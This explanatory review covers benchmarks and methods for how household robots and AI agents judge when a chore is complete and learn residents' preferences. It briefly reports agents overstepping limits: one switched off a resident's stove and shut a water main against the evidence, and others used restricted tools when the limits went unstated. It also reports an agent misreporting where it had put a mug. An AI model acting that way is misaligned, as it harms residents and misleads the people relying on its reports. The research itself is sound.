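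The Q-score is useful for comparing robots, but it doesn't measure how satisfied a household would be, because every subgoal has the same weight. Forgetting the water lowers the score as much as forgetting the hamburger, even though the hamburger is most of the lunch and water is easy to get from a tap. A kitchen with a *Q* of 0.9 might be missing one spoon from a drawer, or it might still have raw chicken juice on the counter.

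### The BEHAVIOR Challenge

The original BEHAVIOR was far too hard for the robots of its time. In 2021, Srivastava and colleagues trained a standard learning algorithm to control a simulated robot's movements on the 12 simplest activities, and it met no subgoals in any of them. Four years later, the organisers opened a public contest, the BEHAVIOR Challenge, with 50 tasks from BEHAVIOR-1K. For each task, competitors received 200 recordings of a person completing the chore by controlling the robot remotely. The contest's *Challenge Leaderboard* ranks entries by Q-score.

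An independent team, Robot Learning Collective, won in 2025 with a Q-score of 0.260 (26%), but completed only 12.4% of its attempts in full. The 2026 contest had 100 tasks, including the original 50, and allowed less time. *WAM is capable in BEHAVIOR-1K* (He, Ye and colleagues, 2026) describes the entry that came second, with a Q-score of 0.615. *One Policy for 100 Household Tasks* (Larchenko, Zarin and colleagues, 2026) reports that the 2025 winners came ninth.

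| Entry | Tasks | Q-score | Fully completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025, first place | 50 | 0.260 | 12.4% |
| 2025, second place | 50 | 0.251 | 11.4% |
| 2025, third place | 50 | 0.159 | 10.8% |
| 2026, second place | 100 | 0.615 | 41.2% |
| 2026, ninth place | 100 | 0.446 | 27.3% |

In 2025, the second- and third-placed teams fully completed almost the same share of attempts, but their Q-scores were far apart. Much of the difference came from chores that neither team finished. Someone who wants the kitchen done might care more about the last column than the official ranking.

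The improvement between the two years is large, and easier tasks do not explain it. On the 50 tasks that appeared in both contests, the score of Larchenko and colleagues' learned policy rose from 0.260 to 0.371. But the policy improved at carrying out chores whose goals the organisers had already fixed. Other benchmarks hide the goal to test whether the agent can infer one, but the BEHAVIOR Challenge was not designed to test this.

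The winning entry of 2025 replaced written instructions with 50 learned task identifiers, according to *Task adaptation of Vision-Language-Action model* (Larchenko, Zarin and Karnatak, 2025). It was built on a vision-language-action model, which normally takes camera images and a written instruction and produces movements. Each identifier is a list of 2,048 numbers set during training, and it selects a task much as a programme button does on a washing machine. The team considered the replacement reasonable because the contest had a fixed set of tasks and required "very limited generalization".

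This design was right for the contest, but a home robot that used it would have no way to take in an instruction such as "clean the kitchen, but leave the jigsaw". It learns what finished means from 200 recordings of each chore, all of which satisfy the same goal condition. If a household wanted something different, somebody would have to make new recordings and retrain the robot. A high score is therefore evidence that such a policy can reproduce the standard in its recordings, but not that it can infer what a particular household wants.

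The ninth-placed entry in 2026 kept the task identifiers for its learned policy. The second-placed entry used written task instructions alongside them, but it trained on the same 100 tasks it faced in the contest, so it did not have to interpret an unfamiliar request or choose between two residents' ideas of tidy.

### The simulator decides when to stop

In the BEHAVIOR Challenge, an attempt ends automatically once every part of the goal is true, so the robot does not have to recognise or signal that it has finished. A robot that stops too early loses credit for the subgoals it has not met. The contest cannot detect or penalise a robot that would have kept cleaning after success, because the attempt has already ended.

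This affected how the 2025 winners trained their next robot. The people who recorded the demonstrations often kept the robot going after the task was complete, and the 2025 policy learned from that footage too. When Larchenko and colleagues reviewed the policy's failures, they found that the extra footage had often led it to stop before it had met the goal. For 2026, they trimmed every recording to end at the moment of success. On ten tasks that they reviewed in both years, failures caused by doing steps in the wrong order, a category that included these early stops, fell from 13.0 to 6.7. The counts include decimals because they split failures with several causes between categories. They also changed how they divided tasks into stages, which may explain part of the drop.

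Cutting the recordings was a good solution for the contest, but it removed what a person does after finishing. The new policy therefore has no examples of stopping, which a home robot would need. In a real kitchen, no simulator would end the attempt, and the robot might start undoing its own work or repeat a step. Its builders would have to add some other way for it to stop.

The same report describes a test in which OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra controlled the robot on 14 tasks where the learned policy did badly. Astra first practised on other versions of each task, with access to the formal goal definition and a readout of which conditions were currently true. During the scored attempts, it had only the cameras, the robot's own position readings and what it had learned in practice. It averaged a Q-score of 0.639, compared with 0.108 for the learned policy.

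Most of Astra's difficulties were physical, such as pouring or placing things precisely. But Larchenko and colleagues also report that it could get stuck in a loop when an unfinished task looked complete. It had the standard but could not always detect whether the scene met it, so giving a home robot the right standard would solve only part of the problem.

### Which chores get left out

Benchmark designers also tend to choose chores with an end that a computer can verify. The original BEHAVIOR left out activities that involved other people or animals, or needed heavy simulation of liquids or soft materials. OmniGibson has since made liquids and cloth easier to include, but designers are still selective about which chores they use.

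*PAIR* (Pyo, Kim and colleagues, November 2026) is a benchmark set in a simulated smart home, built on OmniGibson, where a robot can operate appliances by hand or through software. The researchers asked people what they would want such a robot to do and kept 1,443 usable requests from 108 participants. Of these, 871 involved an appliance or sensor and also required work that software alone could not do, such as loading a washing machine.

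They then narrowed these down to tasks that the simulator could run and check. They removed 327 that the simulator could not carry out, usually because it lacked the necessary objects, appliance functions, goal conditions or skills. They dropped another 38 that did not involve handling an object, and 110 that required the robot to hand something to a person, notify the user or wipe a surface. This left 396 of the 871 requests, from which they chose 40 tasks.

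PAIR mainly tests how robots use appliances, and it dropped some requests for practical reasons. However, the dropped requests include some of the most relevant to deciding when a chore is done, so PAIR cannot show how well a robot handles them. A simulator can easily check whether a dishwasher is loaded, closed and running, but whether "wipe the table" is finished depends on how clean the person wants it. Notifying the user also matters, because a robot that is unsure whether it has finished could explain what it has left undone.

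Pyo and colleagues tested two robot control models, each in three configurations, on the 40 remaining tasks. No configuration completed any of the 120 test episodes. Most of the trouble was physical. Even when the researchers supplied perfect plans and let the robot operate appliances through software, more than 90% of the unsuccessful attempts failed at moving to a place, picking something up or operating a door.

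Some of the failures, though, happened because the system couldn't detect whether a step was finished. In some configurations, a vision-language model checked progress every five seconds and could let the current step continue, wait or issue a new instruction. Without software control of the appliances, it never chose to continue or wait. Over 80% of the instructions it replaced had run for only five seconds, although the control models typically needed more than 20 seconds to pick something up when they worked alone. The model was moving on before the robot had a realistic chance to finish, even though every task in the test had an explicit goal.

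## How well do agents do when the completion standard is not stated?

Agents do much worse when the instruction leaves out part of the completion standard. Several benchmarks published in 2026 test this by scoring an agent against a goal it is not shown. The best model in a simulated smart home passed 12 of 20 tasks, and the best robot system in a tidying test earned 21% of the available points. These scores also depend on how well the robot sees and moves, and some hidden goals may be impossible for any visitor to guess.

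### A dryer finishes and nobody gives an instruction

*HomeLoop* (ElMallah, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) puts AI models in charge of a humanoid robot and the networked devices of a simulated house. Each of the 20 tasks starts with an alert from a device or a message from a resident. The model receives the alert, a list of rooms and a general instruction to find out what is happening and help the residents. It can then read sensors, look through cameras, send messages and direct the robot.

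The researchers don't tell the model what outcome they require. They write that outcome as a set of named checks, and a run succeeds only if every check holds. Some checks apply to the state of the house at the end, and others apply at every step, such as a rule that the stove must stay on.

One chore begins when the dryer reports that its cycle has ended. It has three checks:

- no garment remains in the drum
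- the laundry is in the basket
- the robot's hands are empty

The model has to decide that the alert requires physical work, find the dryer, move every garment to the basket and let go of the last one. It then ends the run itself by writing a summary. The scope is everything in the drum, the target state is "in the basket" and the threshold is zero garments left behind, but none of this is in the alert.

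GPT-6 Astra emptied the dryer in both runs, while the other five models (Gemini Robotics-ER 2, Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-6 Luna, Gemma 4 31B and Qwen3.5-9B) each failed twice. No model passed the benchmark's other chore, in which the resident has just left home and the checks require a shut window, a lamp switched off and a secured door.

Astra also had the best overall score, 61.9%, with the five task families weighted equally. Clumsy movement explains little of the shortfall, because the simulator works out the robot's paths and grasps. It also labels any object that is visible and well lit. A scripted program with full knowledge of the simulated house passed every task.

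The models therefore failed mainly by looking at the wrong things, taking the wrong actions or stopping at the wrong time. In 102 of the 122 failed runs, the model ended the run itself. In some of these runs, it may have stopped without counting the job as finished, since its instructions also let it stop when it could make no more progress.

This makes *HomeLoop* a better test of stopping than the BEHAVIOR Challenge, where the simulator ends the attempt as soon as the robot succeeds. *RoboQuest* (2026) uses a similar idea in simulated kitchens. The robot ends an attempt by physically pressing a SUBMIT button, and every goal condition must hold when it presses the button.

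ElMallah and colleagues found that models made forbidden interventions in 42 failed runs and missed required ones in only 16. In the two chores, the models did too little, although those totals might suggest that agents tend to do too much. Luna failed both chores twice, yet the researchers recorded no missed interventions for it, so that category evidently leaves out undone chores. The models readily acted on alarms but mostly didn't treat a finished dryer as a job to do.

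Even Astra, which had succeeded with the dryer, left the laundry in the drum when the researchers showed it the cost of each action. It notified the resident instead, which it described as "the best inexpensive option".

### When the household has written its rules down

A household could also record its standard once and expect the robot to apply it to every later request. *RobotAgentBench* (Mao, Cao and colleagues, 2026) tested this in 50 simulated layouts based on a real home. The robot receives a short request and a "household memory", a text about the residents' preferences, routines and storage arrangements, but no list of the jobs to do.

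For "tidy the room", the memory specifies where belongings go and how to sort waste. In the published example, a book, a cap, a remote control, a notebook, a wallet and a glasses case are out of place, and there is a used cup and an empty can. The robot has to:

1. look around and compare each object's position with the memory
2. return the six belongings to their places
3. put the cup in the waste and the can in the recycling
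4. check the coffee table for stains, brush off any it finds and put the brush back
5. leave alone everything that is already in the right place

The table in this example has no stains, so brushing it would be over-cleaning. The rule about correctly placed objects is a protected condition that stops a robot from rearranging a whole room to suit a general idea of tidiness. However, the scoring rules list a deduction for disturbing something the robot has already put away, but not for moving an object that was in the right place from the start.

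The score is the share of available points the robot earns, with partial credit for each job. An attempt ends after 120 simulated seconds without a gain in score, so the robot doesn't have to recognise that the room is tidy.

Mao and colleagues also ran simpler tests that rely less on skilled movement. In the discovery test, the robot only has to touch the objects that need attention. In the reasoning test, it touches the one object that fits a description, such as the umbrella for someone who needs to keep their shoulders dry. In a third test, the robot receives explicit instructions and is scored on how well it carries them out. The table shows the results in per cent. Codex, Claude Code and Antigravity CLI are coding agents, AI systems that control the robot by writing and running programs.

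| System | Explicit instructions | Discovery by touch | Reasoning by touch | Tidy the room |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex (GPT-6 Astra) | 32.4 | 35.2 | 38.3 | 17.4 |
| Codex after ten rounds of improving its own tools | 36.8 | 33.3 | 63.3 | 20.7 |
| Codex with a learned control policy | 42.5 | 37.2 | 73.3 | 17.6 |
| Claude Code (Opus 5.5) | 20.6 | 24.5 | 60.0 | 9.5 |
| Antigravity CLI (Gemini 4 Argon) | 29.2 | 36.5 | 80.0 | 6.0 |
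| InternVLA-A1.5, a learned policy alone | 11.3 | 0.7 | 10.8 | 0.7 |

Antigravity CLI touched the right object 80% of the time but earned only 6% of the points for tidying, so choosing the object was not its main difficulty. Even with explicit instructions, no system scored above 42.5%, so a robot that understood the household's rules perfectly would still do badly.

Discovery scores were much lower than the best reasoning scores, which suggests that noticing what needs doing is harder than choosing among objects in view. But the robot also has to travel around the room and reach things to score in the discovery test, and movement can affect scores a lot. In the three Codex rows, which all use the same AI model, better tools for moving the robot nearly doubled the reasoning score. The touch tests reduce the effect of poor movement but don't remove it.

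In the open-ended scenarios, the coding agents often planned suitable jobs but then got stuck repeating one of them. Mao and colleagues found that 82.1% of the execution problems they identified concerned motion. This figure covers only problems in carrying out an action, so it doesn't measure how often an agent chose the wrong thing to do.

### Requirements that people leave unsaid

Most instructions also rely on common sense. Someone who asks for a cloth to go in the drawer probably means a clean cloth. *ADAPT* (Chen, Liang and colleagues, 2026) presents DynAfford, a benchmark built around such requirements. In about half of its simulated tasks, everything is ready for use. In the rest, the instruction is the same, but the cloth is dirty, a pan has been used or the microwave is occupied, so the robot has to clean the object or wait.

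The dirty cloth involves the completion standard, because the cloth must end up "clean and in the drawer". The occupied microwave is only an obstacle to the goal.

CAPEAM was the strongest of the five older agent systems tested. In rooms like those it had trained in, it completed 37.9% of the ordinary tasks but only 2.2% of the altered ones. In new rooms, it completed 37.1% of the ordinary tasks and 1.4% of the altered ones, although the new-room test set had no dirty-cloth tasks. The altered tasks take more steps, which may explain some of the drop.

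Chen and colleagues then gave CAPEAM an add-on that inspects an object before using it and picks a remedy, such as cleaning or waiting. In one comparison on altered tasks, this raised success from 6.2% to 27.7%. A rule-based version that read each object's true state from the simulator reached 46.2%. The gap between the two versions suggests that the add-on often misjudged objects' states. Even with the true states, more than half of the attempts failed, so other problems in planning or execution remained. The most capable general model in these tests was GPT-4o, and a current model might do much better.

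In *VAGUEBENCH*, Qu, Fu and colleagues (2026) removed words from the instruction and left the house unchanged. They made 1,303 pairs of instructions, each with a detailed version and a shorter one meant to describe the same task. For example, they dropped "in the sink" from an instruction to wash a cabbage and put it on the counter. Given the shorter version, one agent tried to use the tap instead of the sink.

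Success rates fell for all six agents tested, by eight percentage points on average. GPT-4o dropped from 49.1% to 39.5%, and Qwen2.5-VL-72B from 43.5% to 28.4%. Much of the drop came from planning failures, before the robot moved. GPT-4o produced an empty or useless plan for 10.3% of the detailed instructions and 18.9% of the short ones. In 270 trials with a real robot arm, success fell from 77.8% to 45.9%. Qu and colleagues suggest that noisy camera images and imprecise movements made the drop larger.

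A simple change to the prompt reduced the share of successes Qwen lost with the shorter wording from 35% to 11%. The change was to tell Qwen to concentrate on the target object and its final state, and to assume nothing that the instruction didn't state. This works when the missing words make no difference to the task, but in DynAfford, a robot that assumed nothing unstated would put the dirty cloth straight in the drawer.

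### Leaving out the goal or the limits

*AM-BENCH* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested AI agents on 48 tasks, each with complete and incomplete instructions. The tasks are digital, such as setting directory permissions or transcribing audio, and none involves a robot. The researchers paired five AI models with four harnesses, the software that supplies a model with tools and context. They ran 2,880 attempts with each version of the instructions.

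Each attempt received separate scores for completion and compliance, and success required both. Completion meant that the agent produced the required result by the required steps. Compliance meant that it respected the task's restrictions, including any that the researchers had removed from the instructions.

| Missing from the instructions | Completion | Compliance | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 77.0% | 98.7% | 76.5% |
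| The goal, deliverable or completion requirement | 13.8% | 92.5% | 12.5% |
| Key inputs or sources | 21.0% | 91.9% | 19.4% |
| Restrictions | 77.5% | 4.7% | 0.0% |

Most agents left the job undone when they weren't told the goal. When the instructions left out the restrictions instead, agents finished as often as before but broke a rule in every job they completed. Zero successes in 2,880 attempts probably reflects the design of the tasks as well as the agents' judgement. The researchers had placed restricted tools alongside the permitted ones, and an agent that hadn't been told about the restrictions might see no reason to avoid them.

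Agents that asked for missing information received no reply. Huang and colleagues estimated that if those agents had received the full instructions instead, success would have risen from 12.5% to 36.6% when the goal was missing, but only from zero to 3.2% when the restrictions were missing. Agents rarely asked about restrictions, presumably because they could finish without knowing them.

The percentages don't apply to a home, where a robot can see clues such as a half-finished jigsaw, whereas a deleted rule about a file may leave no trace. The difference between the two kinds of error probably does apply there. A robot may leave the kitchen half done if it doesn't know the scope, or finish the kitchen but throw away a letter if it doesn't know about a protected condition.

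### Which parts of the standard agents miss

Agents often get the **scope** wrong by not noticing that something is part of the job, as with the dryer. Scope also includes any mess the robot makes. *Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?* (2026) points out that real requests include unstated obligations, such as turning off a running tap or closing a cabinet the robot has opened. Goal conditions usually omit these, as BEHAVIOR's did with the oven door.

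An agent may get the **target state** wrong because it misunderstands where an object should go, or because it knows the right place but fails to put the object there. When Qu and colleagues removed some of the words describing where an object should go, success fell by 18.6 points. In one example, the agent cooked a tomato but put it in the wrong spot near the sink. In two of the *HomeLoop* homes, Gemma knew the right destination but mistook one table for another. It put a mug on the dining table and reported that it was on the coffee table.

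These benchmarks barely test the **threshold**. The clearest test is a *HomeLoop* task in which a resident asks the robot to water the plants. The hidden check requires the dry plant's soil moisture to reach at least 0.3. In one home, the office plant started at 0.1 and the living-room plant at 0.7, so only the office plant needed water. Four of the six models passed in both runs in the main house. The sensors gave them the moisture as a number, so they didn't have to judge it by eye. The check has no upper limit, so a robot could pass after overwatering both plants. None of the five main benchmarks varies how much dirt a household will accept.

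Some failures on **protected conditions** happened because the agent acted before looking. In one *HomeLoop* task, a resident's cooking sets off the smoke alarm, and the robot must leave the stove on. Astra switched the stove off within 0.6 seconds of simulated time, before taking a picture, and identified the resident at the stove about 15 seconds later. In another task, Astra photographed a tipped watering can, which was evidence that the water main should stay on, but shut the main off anyway.

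Gemma was the only model to leave the resident's cooking alone in the main house, but it switched off the stove in seven of the eight other homes tested. A good result in one house is therefore weak evidence that an agent can identify what it must protect.

### Could a competent guest pass?

A hidden goal may only reflect its author's taste. In Bench2Dex, another benchmark, the instruction is to put three condiments in a box, but the success check also requires the soy sauce and vinegar bottles to stand upright. *Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?* criticises this requirement because the instruction never mentions it. Many people would stand the bottles up anyway, but someone with a shallow box and tight lids might lay them down.

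A reasonable test is whether a competent guest could pass with the same information as the robot, but none of the five main benchmarks reports a human score. ElMallah and colleagues' scripted program shows that their tasks are possible, but they wrote it to satisfy the checks and gave it access to the state of the house. They acknowledge that the checks "encode prescribed policies".

*VAGUEBENCH* comes closest to a human test. Three annotators had to agree independently that each short instruction kept the meaning of the long one and was unambiguous in its setting. But they saw both versions, so they already knew what the short one was supposed to mean. For example, one pair shortens an instruction to cook a tomato in the microwave to "cook the tomato", and someone who saw only the short version might reasonably use a pan.

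The tidying task in *RobotAgentBench* holds up best against this objection. A guest could read where everything goes, so the low scores there can't be blamed on an unguessable preference. The smoke alarm task also seems fair, since most guests would look at the stove before turning off the alarm. In DynAfford, a guest would probably notice the dirty cloth but might put it in the laundry. The published goal requires the cloth to be clean and in the drawer but not dry, so a robot could apparently pass by rinsing it and putting it away wet.

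The missing-goal tasks in *AM-BENCH* are a less fair test. One names a file but doesn't say what to do with it, and the hidden goal is to count its lines. A competent person would ask what to do, and without an answer would do little better than the agents. The 12.5% success rate therefore shows how much agents depend on being given a goal, but not that they are worse than people at guessing one.

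The dryer task is harder to judge. Some residents would want their clothes in the basket before they crease, others would want them folded, and others would rather get a message than have a robot handle their underwear. Astra failed when it notified the resident and left the laundry where it was, but a polite guest might well have done the same.

Researchers could settle such cases by giving several people the robot's alert and controls without showing them the checks. If nearly everyone emptied the dryer into the basket, the check would reflect a common expectation. If half of them left the clothes alone, the robot would need information about the laundry's owner.

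## Can a robot learn a household's standard from examples, corrections and the home itself?

A robot can learn where a household keeps things from a few examples. There is much less evidence that it can learn how clean a counter has to be or which surfaces a chore covers. Preference learning means inferring what a person wants from examples, corrections, choices or the state of the home. Four methods published between 2015 and 2023 introduced the main ideas, and benchmarks published since 2025 show where they fall short.

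### Borrowing from people with similar shelves

Online shops recommend products by finding customers with similar tastes, a technique called collaborative filtering. Abdo, Stachniss and colleagues (2015), in *Collaborative Filtering for Predicting User Preferences for Organizing Objects*, applied it to shelves. Kitchens have different shelves, so their method doesn't predict an object's location directly. It predicts whether a person would put two objects together, on a scale from 0 (apart) to 1 (together):

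*r* = *μ* + *b*(pair) + *b*(person) + *s*(pair) · *t*(person)

Here *μ* is the average of all known ratings. *b*(pair) is high for pairs that most people keep together, such as salt and pepper, and low for pairs such as candy and vinegar. *b*(person) is a person's general tendency to group things. The last term captures taste. To calculate it, the program multiplies *s* and *t*, two short lists of usually three numbers each, item by item and adds up the products.

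The program starts with random numbers in *s* and *t* and adjusts them until the formula reproduces the known ratings as closely as possible. Nobody decides in advance what the numbers stand for. The method is called factorisation because it replaces a huge, mostly empty table of people and pairs with two small tables, one for the pairs and one for the people.

Here is an invented example with a single taste number per person and *b*(person) set to zero. Ana shelves foods together if she eats them together, while Ben groups them by type. The robot looks at each person's shelves and records 1 for each pair of foods on the same shelf and 0 for each pair on different shelves.

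| Pair | Average (*μ* + *b*) | *s* | Ana | Ben |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pasta and tomato sauce | 0.4 | +0.5 | Seen: 1 | Seen: 0 |
| Pasta and rice | 0.6 | −0.5 | Seen: 0 | Seen: 1 |
| Cereal and honey | 0.3 | +0.4 | Predicted: 0.78 | Predicted: −0.02 |

The taste number that best fits Ana's shelves is 1.2, so the prediction for her cereal and honey is 0.3 + 0.4 × 1.2 = 0.78. Ben's number is −0.8, which gives a prediction of roughly zero. The robot would put Ana's honey with her cereal and keep Ben's apart, though it has never seen either of them store honey. A robot that used the average rating of 0.3 would separate the honey and cereal in both kitchens.

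Abdo and colleagues tested the method on ratings from 1,284 people, who answered "no", "maybe" or "yes" when asked whether they would keep pairs of groceries on the same shelf. Given 12 of a person's answers, the method predicted 65% of the others exactly, compared with 50% when using the average opinion. Most errors confused "maybe" with a definite answer, and only about 2.5% of all predictions mixed up "yes" and "no".

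Knowing which pairs belong together still doesn't fully determine a good arrangement. Someone may want pasta next to both rice and tomato sauce, but not rice next to tomato sauce. In another test, 16 people rated every pair among 11 objects, so the program didn't have to predict any ratings. Only five people accepted its proposed shelves without changes, although participants moved just two objects on average.

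This method finds similar people by how they arrange their shelves rather than by age or nationality, but it needs data from many other households before it can help a new one.

### Describing a person's style with a few numbers

Pairs of objects are enough for filling shelves but not for laying a table, where exact positions matter. Kapelyukh and Johns (2021), in *My House, My Rules*, trained a neural network called NeatNet to learn positions. It has two halves and learns in three steps:

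1. The encoder takes a scene that a person has arranged and reduces it to a short list of numbers, the person's style vector.
2. The decoder takes the style vector and the names of the objects, and tries to rebuild the scene.
3. Training adjusts both halves to reduce the squared distance between the rebuilt positions and the real ones, plus a penalty that keeps the style vectors from spreading too far apart.

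The style vector is too short to store every position, so the network has to use it for traits that affect many objects at once. When the researchers limited the vector to two numbers in the table-setting task, the vectors for left-handed and right-handed people formed separate clusters.

The researchers collected arrangements of simulated scenes from 75 people and kept eight people's arrangements for testing. In one test, they hid one object in a test person's table arrangement, and NeatNet had to place it. NeatNet placed the fork an average of 1.2 cm from the person's own position, whereas the average position across the training users was off by 15.1 cm. If some people put the fork on the left and others on the right, the average falls somewhere in between, where hardly anyone wants it. For the plate, the average position was slightly better than NeatNet's (off by 1.6 cm against 2.0 cm),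 presumably because nearly everyone puts the plate in the same place.

NeatNet can also place an object it never saw in training, because it starts from a language model's representation of the object's name. Test users rated its placement of a laptop 9.2 out of 10. A simpler method, which places a new object next to the one with the most similar name, scored 1.7 because it put the laptop under the desk with the computer.

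Test users also rated NeatNet's version of a scene they had arranged at 8.8 and an exact copy of their own arrangement at 8.5. With only eight raters, this difference could easily be chance, but Kapelyukh and Johns suggest that the network corrects small slips, such as a crooked fork. In a home, it could also straighten something a resident had angled on purpose.

Each test user had also arranged a tidy scene for the network to learn from, whereas a robot in a real home has to work out for itself when the room looks the way its residents want.

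### Turning examples into a rule

Language models removed the need to collect data from many other people. Wu, Antonova and colleagues (2023), in *TidyBot*, gave a version of GPT-3 a few examples of where one user puts things and had it summarise them as a rule. The model then applied the rule to new objects. One of their examples concerns clothes:

| Example from the user | Prediction for a new object |
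|---|---|
| Yellow shirt: drawer | White shirt: drawer |
| White socks: drawer | Beige shirt: drawer |
| Dark purple shirt: closet | Black socks: closet |
| Black shirt: closet | Navy socks: closet |

The model's rule was to put light-coloured clothes in the drawer and dark-coloured clothes in the closet. When it predicted from the examples without writing a rule, it put the black socks in the drawer, perhaps because the white socks were there. Four examples aren't enough to tell which answer is right. The user might sort by colour, or might keep all socks in the drawer and have some other reason for separating the shirts.

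The researchers tested the method on 96 written scenarios with 672 new objects:

| What the model had to work with | Correct places for new objects |
|---|---|
| Common sense only | 45.6% |
| The user's examples | 78.5% |
| The examples and its own summary | 91.2% |
| A summary written by a person | 97.5% |

Common sense did badly because the scenarios contained many different ways of sorting things. The model's summaries most often failed by listing the example objects without naming a category, which gives no guidance about new objects. Some summaries merged places the user kept separate, for example by replacing "top drawer" and "bottom drawer" with "drawers".

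On a real robot, the system put away 85.0% of 240 objects correctly. The robot's cameras located 92.5% of the objects, and it recognised the category of 95.5% of those. The language model then chose the right place every time, and the robot carried out 96.2% of the movements. All the failures therefore came from seeing or handling objects. However, the users' rules were simple, and the researchers had given the robot the location of every container.

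TidyBot learns the target state, but its designers fixed the rest of the completion standard. The robot picks up the nearest object on the floor, puts it away and repeats this until it finds no more. The scope is therefore everything on the floor, and the threshold is zero objects. The procedure makes no exception for objects that should stay on the floor.

### An intact vase as evidence

The state of a home is evidence of what the people living there care about. *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World* (Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a robot that has to cross a room with a vase in it. Nobody has told the robot to avoid the vase. But someone has been walking around the room and the vase is still intact, so that person probably took care not to break it.

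The reasoning follows Bayes' rule:

P(*θ* | *s*) ∝ P(*s* | *θ*) × P(*θ*)

*θ* stands for the person's preferences and *s* for the state of the home when the robot arrives. P(*θ*) is how likely those preferences seemed before the robot saw the home. P(*s* | *θ*) is the chance that someone with those preferences would have left the home in this state, added up over everything they might have done before the robot arrived. The algorithm searches for the preferences that maximize the left side.

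As an invented example, suppose a careless person has a 10% chance of breaking the vase each time they cross the room, and a careful person has a 1% chance. Before looking, the robot considers the person equally likely to be careless or careful.

| Times the person crossed | Chance it survives a careless person | Chance it survives a careful person | Probability that the person is careful |
|---|---|---|---|
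| 0 | 100% | 100% | 50% |
| 10 | 35% | 90% | 72% |
| 50 | 0.5% | 61% | 99% |

The top row shows a weakness that Shah and colleagues also found in one of their tests. The simulated robot broke the vase because the person never had a reason to walk near it, so the intact vase was not evidence that the person cared about it. When the researchers made the robot consider that the person might have started elsewhere in the room, it avoided the vase.

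The algorithm passed the other five tests, all in small grid worlds. In one, a toy train needed a new battery to keep running. A robot designed to change as little as possible would not use up the battery, but the algorithm inferred that the person wanted the train to run, because the train was running and a battery was missing.

This approach could help with protected conditions such as the half-finished jigsaw on the kitchen table. If the jigsaw has been there for three days and the family has eaten around it at every meal, they probably want it left there.

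The test environments were much simpler than a kitchen. The researchers gave the algorithm a full description of how its world worked and a list of features to consider, such as the number of broken vases. *Learning What To Do by Simulating the Past* (2021) describes a later method that learns the features itself and works backwards from the current state to what the person probably did. The paper still concludes that the state of the environment cannot completely replace other information about what people want.

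### Why a messy home is ambiguous

Reading preferences from a home is harder when somebody has just asked the robot to clean it, because the method assumes the home is already roughly how people want it and the request implies that part of it is not. Shah and colleagues add the inferred preferences to the instruction, with a weight that sets how much the instruction counts. The robot leaves the crumbs if the weight is too low, because they were there when it arrived, and may box up the jigsaw if the weight is too high.

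A mess may also have more than one explanation. Suppose the robot finds dirty dishes in the sink at seven in the evening. The residents may not mind them, or they may mind but have had no time to wash up. Let *q* be the chance that they had time. Using invented numbers again, say that dishes would be in the sink 90% of the time if the residents didn't mind them, 90% of the time if they minded but were too busy, and 5% of the time if they minded and had time. Then:

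P(dishes | they mind) = 0.05*q* + 0.9(1 − *q*)

If the residents were almost certainly free (*q* = 0.9), this comes to 13.5%. The dishes are then nearly seven times as likely in a household that doesn't mind them, so they are good evidence that this one doesn't. If the residents probably had no time (*q* = 0.2), it comes to 73%, and the dishes are almost no evidence either way. The robot therefore needs to know how busy the residents were before it can learn much from the dishes.

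Shah and colleagues found the same problem in a test where a simulated person had picked two apples. When the algorithm assumed the person had been there only briefly, it inferred that they wanted apples. When it assumed 100 time steps, it inferred that they didn't care much about apples, since they could have picked many more. A wrong assumption about time mattered less when the algorithm was learning what to avoid, because overestimating how long the person had been there only made an unbroken vase look like stronger evidence that they wanted to avoid breaking it.

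This suggests that a robot can learn more from things people have made an effort to arrange or preserve than from things they have left undone. A row of labelled spice jars took work, so somebody probably wants it that way, whereas a pile of coats may be there because nobody has moved it. The robot could also look at the kitchen just after a resident has finished cleaning it, when whatever remains is less likely to be due to lack of time. It would need to do this several times, because people like Mary in Abarashi's interviews put things away for guests that they normally leave out.

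The evidence also becomes less reliable once the robot starts work. After a month of robot cleaning, the state of the kitchen partly reflects the robot's own choices, which it could mistake for the residents' wishes. If two people share the home, the robot may also be unable to tell whose preferences it is seeing.

### Results since 2025

Newer benchmarks are harder than the tests that made the early methods look good. PARSEC, which Ramachandruni and Chernova published in 2025, contains arrangements by 72 users on single pieces of furniture. For each test, a system sees five of a user's earlier arrangements and a new one that is only partly complete, and has to place the remaining objects. Collin and Ayub (2026), in *Abstention-Aware Personalized Object Rearrangement via Uncertainty-Guided LLM Assistance*, compared several systems on it, including their own, APOLLO:

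| System | Objects placed correctly |
|---|---|
| APOLLO | 61% |
| APOLLO's small personal model alone | 59% |
| ContextSortLM, a language-model method | 59% |
| APRICOT, with its questions to the user switched off | 53% |
| TidyBot, given one earlier arrangement | 44% |

TidyBot's 44% is far below the 91.2% it achieved on its own benchmark. Here it was at a disadvantage because it had only one earlier arrangement to learn from, picked at random. Its original scenarios also followed sorting criteria that could be stated in a sentence, and people's real shelves may not.

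APOLLO trains a small model from scratch for each user and home. The model learns by removing objects from the user's past arrangements and practising putting them back. For each new object, it gives every surface a probability. If the two highest probabilities are close, say 42% and 38%, APOLLO passes the decision to a language model. On PARSEC, it did this for 23% of objects.

APOLLO can also leave an object where it is, which Collin and Ayub call abstention. It abstains when it predicts that the user wouldn't want the object put away anywhere in that room, not because it is unsure. PARSEC has no such objects, so the researchers built another benchmark, APOR, with whole rooms and 30 artificial users. A language model invented the users' arrangements from descriptions such as a person who groups things strictly by category or one who keeps everything within easy reach.

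APOLLO got 39% of decisions right on APOR, compared with 25% for ContextSortLM. But in an average user profile, about 30% of the objects should be left alone, so a robot that never moved anything would score roughly 30%, better than ContextSortLM and not far behind APOLLO. For the profile in which most objects should be left alone, APOLLO scored 77%, while doing nothing would score about 72%.

APOR also includes rooms where some objects are already in the wrong place, as in most real homes. When two of the ten objects were misplaced, APOLLO's score fell by only half a percentage point, so they didn't mislead it much. The benchmark doesn't score whether a system notices or corrects misplaced objects, so this result doesn't show that APOLLO could tidy them up.

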